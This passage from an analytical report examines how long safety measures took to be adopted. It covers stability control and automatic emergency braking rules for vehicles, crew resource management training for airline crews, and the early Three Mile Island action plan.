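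There is still some doubt about the method. In their *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024), af Wåhlberg and Dorn found average reductions of 38 to 75 percent in the main types of crash, but the results varied considerably between studies. They suspect that careful drivers were more likely to buy ESC and that the control crashes may not measure exposure well. The first concern is weaker for NHTSA's comparisons, where every buyer of a model got the system, but it still applies. Only a very large bias could produce a 38 percent reduction if ESC had no effect.

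### The rule

In 2005, Congress required NHTSA to propose a rule by October 2006 that would use stability technology to reduce rollovers, and to finish it by April 2009. NHTSA proposed the rule in September 2006 and issued it in April 2007, two years early. Almost all the comments supported an ESC standard, including those from carmakers, who mainly argued over technical details. A few individuals objected to the cost or worried that the system would take control away from the driver.

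The law required objective tests, which could easily have delayed the rule. NHTSA had a good test for spinning, in which a machine swerves the car at 50 mph. The yaw rate must fall to 35 percent of its peak or less one second after the steering stops, and to 20 percent or less after 1.75 seconds. The car must also move at least 1.83 metres sideways early in the swerve (less for the heaviest vehicles), so that a car that barely responds to the wheel cannot pass. But nobody had a workable test for ploughing, and developing one would have taken several more years.

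NHTSA required carmakers to fit ESC itself because, as it explained in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), a maker could probably meet any single performance test without it. The airbag rules had the same weakness, because makers could satisfy them with automatic belts. NHTSA adapted its definition of ESC from one that an engineers' society had already published, which lists what the system must measure and control.

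The final rule was also stricter than the proposal. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2006) would have required 30, 60 and then 90 percent of each maker's vehicles to comply in the three years from September 2008. The final version raised these shares to 55, 75 and 95 percent, gave credits to makers who complied early, and kept the September 2011 deadline for all new light vehicles.

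The rule easily passed its cost-benefit analysis. NHTSA assumed that 71 percent of new vehicles would have ESC without a rule and counted only the effect on the rest. It estimated that the rule would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year for $985 million, or about $58 per vehicle. Ignoring injuries, that is $390,000 to $640,000 per death prevented in 2005 dollars, or roughly $1 million at most in today's money. The same calculation for airbags gave about $8 million, even at General Motors' low price. NHTSA's own calculation, which also counted injuries and property damage, put the net benefit between $5.6 billion and $11.4 billion a year.

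### The forecast and the later count

NHTSA forecast that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. It later estimated 896 lives saved in 2011, rising to 1,949 in 2015 and totalling 7,024 over the five years. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the 2015 fleet still included many older vehicles. (The Highway Loss Data Institute does not expect ESC to be available on 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2034.)

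The 2015 estimate can be roughly extended to all vehicles. It covers single-vehicle crashes in models with ESC as standard, which accounted for 23.2 percent of the relevant deaths, so about 9,800 people died in such crashes in all vehicles. About 11,700 would have died if the models with standard ESC had not had it. Applying the updated reductions of 38 and 56 percent to that total gives 4,400 to 6,600 lives saved a year with ESC in every vehicle. The low end of NHTSA's forecast looks about right and the high end too optimistic, partly because deaths in these crashes had fallen since 2005 for other reasons.

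### Whether the rule only confirmed the market

Viano, Parenteau and Teoh (2024) report in *Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts* that American carmakers announced, within a month of the insurance institute's study, that they would make ESC standard on SUVs. They describe NHTSA's schedule as "after the fact" and say that essentially all new light vehicles had the system by model year 2009. This account can be checked against NHTSA's figures, because the agency collected carmakers' plans in the summer of 2006 and later published what they built.

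| Model year | Cars, planned | Cars, built | Light trucks, planned | Light trucks, built | Minimum under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29% | 22% | 54% | 53% | None |
| 2008 | 36% | 25% | 64% | 69% | None |
| 2009 | 44% | 47% | 72% | 85% | 55% |
| 2010 | 52% | 76% | 74% | 87% | 75% |
| 2011 | 65% | 92% | 77% | 94% | 95%, less credits |

Fewer than half of new cars had ESC in model year 2009, so the claim about that year is wrong. Viano and colleagues are mostly right that the market led for light trucks, because makers had exceeded their own plans before the phase-in began. The share of cars with ESC was below plan until the phase-in, then rose from 25 to 92 percent in three years. The plans and the production figures come from different counts, so gaps of a few points mean little. The 27-point gap for cars in 2011 is too large for that difference to explain.

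That gap may understate the effect of regulation, because makers drew up their 2006 plans after Congress had ordered a rule, and some probably took it into account. But publicity about the crash studies might have pushed makers beyond those plans even without a rule. NHTSA estimated that the rule would account for a little over a quarter of the lives that ESC would eventually save.

Safety Research & Strategies made the opposite complaint in July 2004, that American makers had been slow. Ford began developing the technology in the early 1990s and tested it on SUVs, but first sold it in the United States on a luxury car, the 1999 Lincoln LS. Around model year 2004, its large SUVs got a version that also senses rollover. Although the NTSB had urged Ford to fit ESC to its 15-passenger vans, which were especially prone to rolling over, the company did not plan to do so until 2006. Suppliers complained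 that carmakers disliked advertising that drew attention to rollovers and sold ESC only in expensive option packages.

Development work in the early 1990s does not show that Ford could have sold the system then, since Mercedes needed until 1995 to bring it to market. Suppliers also struggled to meet demand around 1999, and there was no crash evidence until 2003. The avoidable delay for SUVs was therefore probably five to nine years at most. It ended soon after the complaint, and by model year 2007 ESC was much more common on light trucks than on cars. Cost is a poor excuse for the delay, because Mercedes had decided in 1997 to fit ESC to one of its cheapest cars.

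## Automatic emergency braking and adoption without a rule

NHTSA's 2007 rule on stability control required roughly the system that carmakers were already selling. Its rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a crash is imminent, instead required a version that almost no car on sale could match, after carmakers had put a more modest version in almost every new car without a rule. The modest version took about 17 years from its first sale to reach 95 percent of new vehicles. The demanding one will take 23 years, or 25 if NHTSA adopts the delay it proposed in November 2026.

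### How the system works and what it prevents

An AEB system uses cameras, radar or both to detect what is in front of the car, and a computer calculates how fast the gap is closing. If a collision looks imminent, the system warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, the system applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. Newer versions also recognise pedestrians.

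Automatic braking is much harder at high speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 48 metres from 62 mph. At the higher speed the system has to start braking six times as far away, when the car ahead may still turn off or the driver may still steer round it. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash, so engineers have to balance missed crashes against false alarms.

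The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated in 2020 that cars with AEB have 50 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and a 2022 estimate puts the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 25 to 27 percent. NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), cites both. These estimates cover systems designed before the rule, so they are weak evidence of how many crashes a compliant system would prevent.

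Halving rear-end crashes saves relatively few lives because few of these crashes are fatal. In 2019, police recorded nearly 2.2 million involving light vehicles, which killed 1,798 people, or about one per 1,200 crashes. Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians that year and injured 76,000, so about one in 13 of the pedestrians they hurt died. Most of the people AEB could save are therefore probably pedestrians. But 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when cameras work worst.

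### Two versions and their lags

NHTSA traces research on AEB to the 1990s. Systems that only warned the driver went on sale in the United States in model year 2000, and automatic braking followed in model year 2006, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS. By model year 2015, AEB was still standard on only 6 percent of model lines and optional on another 33 percent.

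In January 2016 IIHS reported that AEB was reducing rear-end crashes on real roads. Two months later, IIHS and NHTSA announced a voluntary commitment by 20 manufacturers that together sold more than 99 percent of new light vehicles in the United States. The manufacturers promised to put AEB on at least 95 percent of their vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds, and then to extend this to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, which include large pickups and vans.

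The promise's technical requirements were easy to meet. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A system could therefore qualify even if the car still hit a stationary vehicle at 15 mph instead of 25.

All 20 makers had reached 95 percent by the end of 2023, according to a Reuters report carried by the French financial site Boursorama. NHTSA gives the original deadline as September 2022 and IIHS as 2023, probably because makers counted the production year that began in September 2022. Stellantis was the last to meet the goal for heavier vehicles, based on vehicles it produced up to August 2026.

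| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence from real crashes, January 2016 | All 20 makers at 95%, end of 2023 | 8 years |
| First sale, model year 2006 | All 20 makers at 95%, end of 2023 | 17 years |
| First sale, model year 2006 | Final rule, May 2024 | 18 years |
| First sale, model year 2006 | Current compliance date, September 2029 | 23 years |
| First sale, model year 2006 | Proposed compliance date, September 2031 | 25 years |
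| First sale with pedestrian detection, model year 2011 | Current or proposed compliance date | 18 or 20 years |

Small manufacturers get one more year in each case. Automatic emergency braking took eight years to go from crash evidence to nearly every new car, while stability control took seven years with a rule. The voluntary route was therefore only a year slower, but it produced weaker systems.

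The demanding version is harder to date because the rule may have come before the product. NHTSA says that one model year 2023 vehicle met its requirements, but carmakers point out that it did not avoid contact on every run of the hardest test. If they are right and the first fully compliant car goes on sale in, say, 2028, the rule stage lasts minus four years. Counting from that sale to the proposed 2031 deadline would give a lag of only three years, because the count starts so late. Counting from 2006 avoids the problem, provided the forecaster also says which version marks the end.

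### How crash ratings speed adoption

Carmakers were under pressure from safety ratings as well as from the commitment. IIHS and the federal New Car Assessment Program, which awards up to five stars, publish ratings that buyers can compare and makers can advertise. NHTSA added collision warning to the programme's recommended technologies for model year 2011. It announced in November 2015 that it would add automatic braking, and did so for model year 2018. Euro NCAP, the main European rating programme, began scoring automatic braking in 2014 and pedestrian detection in 2016.

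Unlike a one-off promise, a rating can be made stricter once most cars do well. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later extended it to night-time. In 2024 it replaced its original vehicle-to-vehicle test with a higher-speed one that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Carmakers responded quickly, and the share of tested vehicles that avoided hitting a stationary car on every run at 43.5 mph rose from 10 percent in model year 2023 to 56 percent in model year 2024.

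IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that the share of vehicles rated good in its 1995 frontal crash test grew by an average of 2 percentage points a year, against 6 points for a test introduced in 2012. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests differ in difficulty and IIHS was partly judging its own work. IIHS also found that automatic braking and rear cameras, the two features covered by a promise or a mandate, spread faster after the promise or mandate was announced.

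The 2016 commitment did not cover pedestrian detection, which makes it possible to separate the effect of ratings from that of the commitment. Pedestrian detection was standard on 3 percent of model lines in 2016 and 77 percent in 2023, almost the same as AEB as a whole. NHTSA had doubted that ratings would spread it as fast as other features, because it protects people outside the car. On these figures, that doubt was mostly wrong about availability. However, makers could add pedestrian detection cheaply to cars that already had a suitable camera, and the figures do not measure how well it works in the dark.

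Ratings leave some vehicles at the bottom of the market without safety features, or with weaker versions of them. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, but only about 65 percent met the federal rating tests. NHTSA observed that stability control and rear cameras each reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while they were in the rating programme but not yet compulsory.

Updates to the ratings can also be delayed. The federal programme was due to add pedestrian braking and tougher vehicle tests for model year 2026, but NHTSA postponed the changes by a year. Carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its procedures for pedestrian crash tests, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

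### What the 2024 standard requires

In November 2021 Congress directed the Department of Transportation to require collision warning and automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA proposed a standard in June 2023, received more than 1,000 comments and issued the final rule in May 2024. The rule requires the system to work at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests the car must avoid the target completely, at speeds of up to 62 mph for a vehicle ahead. NHTSA's proposal used 62 mph only where the driver also presses the brake, and 50 mph where the system brakes alone. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and darkness, and two more tests check that the car does not brake unnecessarily.

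NHTSA wanted a stricter minimum standard because the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage happen above 25 mph, the top speed in the voluntary tests. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is about $24 for each of 15 million new vehicles and just under $1 million per death prevented, ignoring injuries. Carmakers objected that the agency had left out some costs. But even at ten times the estimated cost, preventing a death would cost less than the roughly $13 million at which the government values it. The more serious dispute is over whether cars can pass the tests.

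### Whether carmakers can meet it

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents GM, Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai and other large makers, petitioned NHTSA to change the rule in June 2024. Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker filed their own petitions. The Alliance objected mainly to the ban on any contact. It asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6.2 mph and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs.

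Both sides could cite the test data. No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements. In an IIHS sample, three of six vehicles avoided the target on every run, but the tests went no faster than 43.5 mph. The Alliance argued that one car passing some of the time did not show that a whole fleet could pass. It also noted that the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's low-speed tests. In that time, a car travels 1.7 metres at 25 mph and 4.2 metres at 62 mph. To be sure of passing, a maker would have to set the brakes to come on earlier than seems necessary, which may annoy drivers and lead to rear-end crashes.

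NHTSA (2024) rejected these requests in November but granted some smaller changes. It replied that the car that came closest to meeting the new standard had not been designed to do so and cost less than the average new vehicle. It also said that variation between vehicles is an issue for every safety standard, and that the law lets it set standards that require manufacturers to develop new technology. It treated the rise from 10 to 56 percent in the IIHS test as evidence that the industry could comply by 2029.

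That jump shows that carmakers can improve quickly when they have a reason to. It is weaker evidence of what they can do at 62 mph, because a car needs about twice as much distance to stop from that speed as from 43.5 mph. The Alliance's case shows only that the cars of 2023 could not reliably pass. The agency did not dispute that, and the rule gave makers more than five years to build better ones.

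### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. Three days later the new administration ordered agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the effective date of its November amendments. In February the court granted the government's unopposed request to put the case on hold, according to the National Law Review. The government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to propose giving carmakers two more years to comply.

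The proposal of 24 November 2026 would move the deadline for major makers from September 2029 to September 2031 and change some details of the tests. NHTSA also asked for data on whether the standard is practicable and on how often cars brake without cause. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA issues a final rule changing it, though some coverage treated the delay as settled. On 2 December, IIHS still described the agency as seeking an extension. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, so a final decision could not come before early 2027.

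NHTSA justified the delay with preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it does not show whether most cars narrowly failed the hardest runs or many failed badly. In the proposal, NHTSA worried that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them. The Alliance welcomed the proposal and said that without substantial changes to the standard, cars would brake erratically and makers might drop some models.

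Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, pointed out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the department is rushing to put self-driving cars, which also brake automatically, on the road. The 90 percent figure does little to support its case, since it includes systems that only have to meet the weak voluntary test. The group's argument about the harm of waiting is stronger. If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives is right, two more years of non-compliant cars would lead to roughly 720 deaths that the standard would have prevented, or fewer if some makers comply early.

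The episode resembles the airbag dispute of 1981, when a new administration reopened a rule that carmakers opposed. But the 2021 law requires NHTSA to have an AEB standard, so the agency cannot simply withdraw this one. The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement, at least for now, and bases the extra time on test results rather than on the industry's finances.

The European Union adopted a less strict requirement earlier. It required automatic braking on new car models from July 2022 and on all new cars from July 2024, and pedestrian and cyclist detection on all new cars from July 2026. Its tests require a car to avoid a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 25 mph. The American deadline for all new cars comes five years after the European one for vehicle detection, or seven if NHTSA adopts the delay. The United States was three years ahead on stability control. Part of the gap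 in automatic braking reflects the stricter American standard, so comparing only the dates overstates how far the United States is behind.

### Heavy trucks

The 2016 commitment, the star ratings and the 2024 standard do not cover trucks above 10,000 pounds. NHTSA (2023) proposed a separate AEB requirement for these trucks that July, jointly with the agency that regulates trucking companies. The government had planned to publish a revised proposal in 2026, according to the trucking magazine Land Line, but the rule is still pending.

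Truck drivers complain mainly of false braking. In comments to the government, they described systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a curve. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints, and it remains open. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. The frequency of false braking cannot be estimated from 18 complaints, but a vehicle weighing up to 80,000 pounds that stops without warning in traffic can have severe consequences.

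Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told a House committee in 2024 that trucks are too different from cars for the same technology to work equally well. A tanker of moving liquid has to brake differently from a van trailer of paper towels, and the system has to suit both. This is a good reason to test trucks separately, but it does not fully explain why the United States has no rule. The European Union has required automatic braking on most new heavy trucks since November 2015, though it requires only modest performance. Under the phase-in NHTSA proposed, an American rule published in the summer of 2027 would first apply to trucks built from September 2030.

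## Crew resource management, from NASA workshop to required training

Crew resource management (CRM) trains airline crews to share information, challenge each other's mistakes and divide the work. Airlines can teach it in a classroom, without designing a sensor or waiting for owners to scrap old equipment. Even so, US law did not require it of large airlines until March 1998, 19 years after it got its name at a NASA workshop. Small charter operators had until March 2013.

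### Two crashes and a workshop

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM aircraft had begun his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was, and nobody questioned him further.

Twenty-one months later, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. Its landing gear had dropped with a thump, and a cockpit light failed to confirm that the gear had locked. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, the aircraft then waited southeast of the airport for about an hour while the crew dealt with the problem and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The captain told the company he would land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds of fuel. Sixteen minutes before that time, the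 tanks held 5,000 pounds and the engines would burn at least 3,000 by then, leaving at most 2,000 pounds.

The flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would leave them low on fuel. The first officer asked about the fuel more than once, but said outright that they had to land only after an engine had stopped. Ten of the 189 people aboard died. The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding to his crew's warnings. It also faulted the other two for either not understanding the danger or not communicating it. In June 1979 it recommended that the FAA have its inspectors urge airlines to teach participative management to captains and assertiveness to the rest of the crew.

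Research on the problem had started before either crash. A 1972 paper by Elwyn Edwards, a British human-factors researcher, became the basis of a course at KLM in the late 1970s. NASA researchers reviewed jet accidents worldwide from 1968 to 1976 and found more than 60 in which a breakdown between crew members played a significant part. Smith (1979), in *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions*, had airline crews fly a full simulated flight at two levels of workload. Crews made more errors on average at the higher workload, but they differed widely, and the timing and order of their decisions seemed to depend on how well the captain managed the resources around him. NASA published the study the month after the Portland crash, so the experiment must have taken place before it.

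A 1979 NASA workshop brought this work to the airlines. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that research presented there traced the human error in most crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. Many of the airlines left the workshop committed to developing courses.

### The stages

The 1995 rule for large airlines came out on 20 December, so the table counts it as the end of that year.

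| Stage | Large airlines | Length | Small charter operators | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Edwards's paper, 1972, to the workshop, 1979 | 7 years | Same | 7 years |
| Entry | Workshop to United's course, 1981 | 2 years | Same | 2 years |
| Rule | United's course to the final rule, December 1995 | 15 years | United's course to the final rule, January 2011 | 30 years |
| Compliance | Final rule to March 1998 | 2 years | Final rule to March 2013 | 2 years |
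| Turnover | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Total | | 26 years | | 41 years |

United's course was the first comprehensive one in the United States, but Sellards, in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, dates USAir's programme to 1979, which would reduce the entry stage to zero. The end of the research stage is more doubtful, because the workshop agreed on a remedy without showing that it worked. If the research stage must end with evidence that training changes how crews behave in ordinary flights, it ends in about 1993 and lasts 21 years. The entry stage then becomes minus 12 years, because United's course began before that evidence existed.

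Because the training required no hardware, it had no turnover stage, as the last row before the total shows. After the deadline an airline could not use a pilot who had not completed the training, so coverage was complete on that day. For stability control, the turnover stage will probably last about 23 years. But the rule stage for large airlines was about as long as for a device, at 15 years compared with 12 for stability control and 18 for the airbag.

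### Fifteen years before a rule

Most of the 15 years passed before the FAA proposed the rule in December 1994. The agency received 17 comments and issued the final version a year later.

In the meantime, the FAA encouraged airlines to act voluntarily. In December 1986 it began a research programme on crew behaviour, in response to an NTSB recommendation. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines crash killed 156 people. Both pilots had last received CRM training in 1983, in three and a half hours of ground school, and the NTSB responded by asking the FAA to have all large airlines review their crew training. The FAA issued its first advisory circular on CRM in about 1989. Its *Advanced Qualification Program* (1990) then offered airlines more freedom to design their own training if they included CRM.

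By 1995 about 35 percent of large-airline pilots were receiving the training through the scheme, according to the FAA's final rule, *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995). The agency expected smaller operators to stay out, which was one of its reasons for requiring the training. The idea was not new to these operators. Lee and Lauber (1984), in *Flight Training Technology for Regional/Commuter Airline Operations*, describe a NASA workshop in September 1983 at which regional airlines had a working group on it. The 1995 rule covered regional airlines if their aircraft needed two pilots or had at least ten passenger seats.

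Airlines needed time to comply even though there was nothing to build. More than 76,000 pilots and flight engineers had to take the course, and 84,000 flight attendants and dispatchers had until March 1999 to do the same. Flight attendants' unions wanted each deadline a year earlier, but the FAA refused because airlines would have had to pull people out of their normal training cycle. Instructors and classroom days limited the pace, much as factory tooling does for cars.

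The FAA took another 15 years to require the training for charter operators. The NTSB had recommended it in 1995, 2001 and 2003, and it was on the board's list of most wanted improvements, according to AIN's *FAA Finalizes CRM for Part 135 Operators* (2011). According to the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2011), poor crew management was a direct cause of 24 charter accidents between 1997 and 2008, which killed 83 people.

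The most likely explanation for the delay is that the FAA gave small operators a low priority, although the agency does not discuss the delay in the rule. Cost and opposition do not explain it, since the training would cost an average operator about $450 a year and all seven comments on the proposal generally supported it. The FAA assumed that all 26 operators with more than 100 crew members already gave the training voluntarily, but that only 40 of the 400 medium-sized operators and none of the 1,199 smallest did. It also reported that all nine operators it surveyed gave the training, which fits those assumptions only if most of the nine were large.

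### Five generations of one course

The table gives CRM a single end date, but its content changed considerably between 1981 and 1998. Helmreich and colleagues divide CRM into five generations.

| Generation | Began | What crews learned | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1981 | Their own management style, through psychological tests and games | Some pilots called it "charm school" |
| Second | About 1986 | Briefings, teamwork and awareness of the situation | Some pilots still objected to the jargon |
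| Third | Early 1990s | Specific skills, such as using automation, often alongside cabin crew | Broader courses may have blurred the focus on error |
| Fourth | 1990 onwards | The same skills as part of technical training and checklists | Crews could lose sight of the purpose |
| Fifth | Late 1990s | How to avoid errors, catch them early and limit the damage | Nobody had yet measured its effect |

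United modelled its first course on a corporate programme for improving managers. In one popular exercise of the period, pilots ranked the supplies they would need to survive on the moon. In the second generation of courses, the focus shifted from the individual pilot to the group, and the name changed from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management. The generations overlap because an airline could keep teaching an old version after others had adopted a newer one.

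The date when CRM training became standard depends on how much training counts. A 1987 survey of whether pilots had received CRM training would have counted both Northwest pilots. Yet the most effective programmes the FAA knew of in 1995 gave pilots about 12 hours of initial training, more than three times what those two had received, followed by regular refreshers. The FAA proposed minimum hours but dropped them after United and others argued that hours were a poor measure of quality. It decided to judge each programme on whether it met its objectives, and it could give credit for earlier courses.

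By March 1998, therefore, every large-airline pilot had taken some approved course. If standard use means practising these skills as a crew in a simulator, the research had still not reached it, because the rule allowed simulator sessions but did not require them. A count of separate CRM courses could also miss the airlines that had adopted the training most thoroughly, since participants at a second NASA workshop, in 1986, expected such courses to eventually become part of ordinary flight training. Two decades later, trainers were still unsure which generation of CRM training they were in, and the symposium recorded in *CRM Vectors 2007* aimed to identify it.

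### Whether the training works

Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) noted that ten years after the workshop, airlines had invested heavily in the training and people were still asking whether it was effective. Smith's simulator study does not answer that question, because it compared crews under different workloads rather than trained and untrained crews. Simulator checks of trained crews are also limited, because a crew that coordinates well while an examiner is grading it may not do so on an ordinary flight.

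Attitude surveys are the easiest evidence to collect. University of Texas researchers surveyed pilots at two large US airlines before the course, just after it and again in 1994. They asked about attitudes that had played a part in accidents, such as whether junior crew members should question the captain. Views on command and communication moved in the intended direction, then slipped back over the following years despite refresher training. Views on the effects of stress, which neither airline had emphasised, hardly changed. This difference is a rough control, since a general change in pilots' outlook would probably have shifted all the answers.

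Observers who ride in the cockpit on normal flights, when no pilot's licence is at stake, provide better evidence. Helmreich and colleagues report that training produced the desired changes in behaviour when it included simulator flights and regular refreshers, but their summary gives no figure for the size of the change. They also found that many pilots ignored what their courses had taught about automation, such as the advice to fly manually rather than reprogram the computer in busy airspace. Every airline had a few pilots who rejected crew resource management, and remedial training did little for them. Courses bought from other airlines had less effect than those an airline developed itself, and American courses did particularly badly in countries where junior staff are reluctant to question a superior.

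The FAA paid for the Texas group's work, and the group's university department filed comments in favour of the 1995 rule, so an independent evaluation would carry more weight. Later reviewers of the wider literature accept that each piece of evidence can be disputed on its own. They infer from the overall pattern, in which crews learn the skills and appear to use them in flight, that the training makes flying safer.

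### Why accident rates cannot settle it

Helmreich and colleagues argue that nobody can ever draw strong conclusions from the accident rate over a finite period, because accidents are too rare and courses vary too much. By the FAA's figures, poor crew coordination was a probable cause of 17 large-airline accidents in 61.55 million flights from 1984 to 1993.

If training prevented a quarter of such accidents, the next ten years would bring about 13 instead of 17, assuming the same traffic. Counts this small vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the count. The difference between the two decades would therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a fall of four could easily be chance. For an even chance of a statistically significant result, an analyst would need about 108 accidents from before the training, or more than 60 years of flying at the same rate,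 and a similar period after it. Growing traffic would shorten the time needed, but airlines would also make many other changes over that period, which would make the effect of the training hard to isolate.

When the FAA wrote the charter rule, it compared large airlines' rates of accidents with causes relevant to CRM in two periods, 1988 to 1997 and the ten years after. The rate fell by 12 percent for all such accidents and 25 percent for fatal ones, but neither fall was statistically significant.

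These figures are probably not an upper bound on what the training could achieve, although the FAA treated them as one. Many pilots had taken a course before 1998, so the comparison is between partly trained and fully trained crews and may understate the effect. Other safety improvements in the same years make the effect look larger.

### The objection that plausibility stood in for proof

The FAA arguably required this training because it sounded sensible, whereas the stability control rule came after studies of thousands of crashes. When Kaps and colleagues wrote *Crew Resource Management* (1999), four years after the airline rule, they could not find any earlier compilation of the literature on the training.

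The government's small-business advocates made a narrower version of this complaint in 1995. They said the FAA had overestimated the benefits for commuter airlines by assuming that training would prevent every accident involving poor coordination, and they suggested looking at the record of operators that already had courses. The FAA replied that it did not expect the training to prevent every such accident. For commuter airlines, the training would pay for itself if it prevented 4 percent of them.

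That answer is convincing for commuter airlines, but they accounted for about $6 million of the cost. CRM training at large airlines would cost $230 million over ten years, and the FAA's analysis showed that it had to be more than 75 percent effective to be worth the money. The later comparison suggested 25 percent at most. Part of the gap exists because the government then placed a lower value on preventing a death. At today's value of about $13 million, by a rough calculation, the training would need to be 40 percent effective, which is still more than the FAA's estimate of its effectiveness.

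The defence of requiring the training is that an agency that insisted on first seeing a fall in the accident rate, the kind of proof available for cars, would still be waiting, while the weaker evidence on behaviour mostly favoured the training. Waiting was also less useful than it had been for the airbag, because a bad airbag can kill a child, whereas a bad course wastes a pilot's day. This is a good argument for the requirement, and a very strong one for charter operators, where preventing two deaths and one serious injury in ten years would have covered the cost. It is a weaker defence of the 1995 cost-benefit analysis, which did not show that the training was worth its price at large airlines.

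The argument also suggests that the FAA could have acted earlier. The agency had no better evidence on accidents in 1995 than in 1981, and the studies of attitudes and behaviour that appeared in between would have taken a few years at most if someone had commissioned them at the start.

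## How long the Three Mile Island action plan took

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to a plan with 176 items. Regulators acted on a few within days, and plants were still working on others 14 years later. The plan therefore has no single adoption lag, and the measured lag depends heavily on whether an analyst counts items, plants or the items at each plant. By December 1990, for example, US plants had completed 99 percent of the requirements that applied to them, but only 26 of the 114 plants had completed them all.

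### The accident and the warnings before it

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a control-room light had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument made the system appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The water fell below the top of the core, and about half the fuel melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and people living nearby received, on average, a smaller radiation dose than a chest X-ray gives.

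Nearly the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators misread the same instrument and cut back the cooling water. The fuel was unharmed because the reactor was running at only about 9 percent of full power and an operator closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

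Several people recognized the danger. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same event at full power could have damaged the core. He proposed telling the company's customers when operators could safely cut back the emergency cooling. Others in the company raised questions about side effects, nobody settled them, and the company sent no instruction before the accident. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently worked out how the instrument could mislead operators during a small leak. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, took his concerns about Davis-Besse to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident. The President's commission on the accident documented much of this in October 1979 and counted nine earlier cases in which a relief valve of this type had stuck open.

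The most important remedy was an instruction to operators, and Dunn had drafted one 13 months before the accident. According to the NRC's *Task II.K*, the agency sent plants nine bulletins between 1 April and 26 July 1979. The first came four days after the accident but 18 months after the incident at Davis-Besse.

### The plan of May 1980

The NRC began imposing requirements before it had a full plan. In September 1979 it wrote to plant operators about the short-term recommendations of a task force on the accident. It gave them 16 months, until January 1981, to carry out the recommendations in two stages.

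The full plan followed in May 1980 and was based mainly on the recommendations of the President's commission. According to the NRC's *TMI Action Plan Items*, the first four chapters set out work for NRC staff or plant operators, and the fifth listed 17 actions for the commissioners. Each item had a lead NRC office, such as the one that licensed reactors or the one that managed research.

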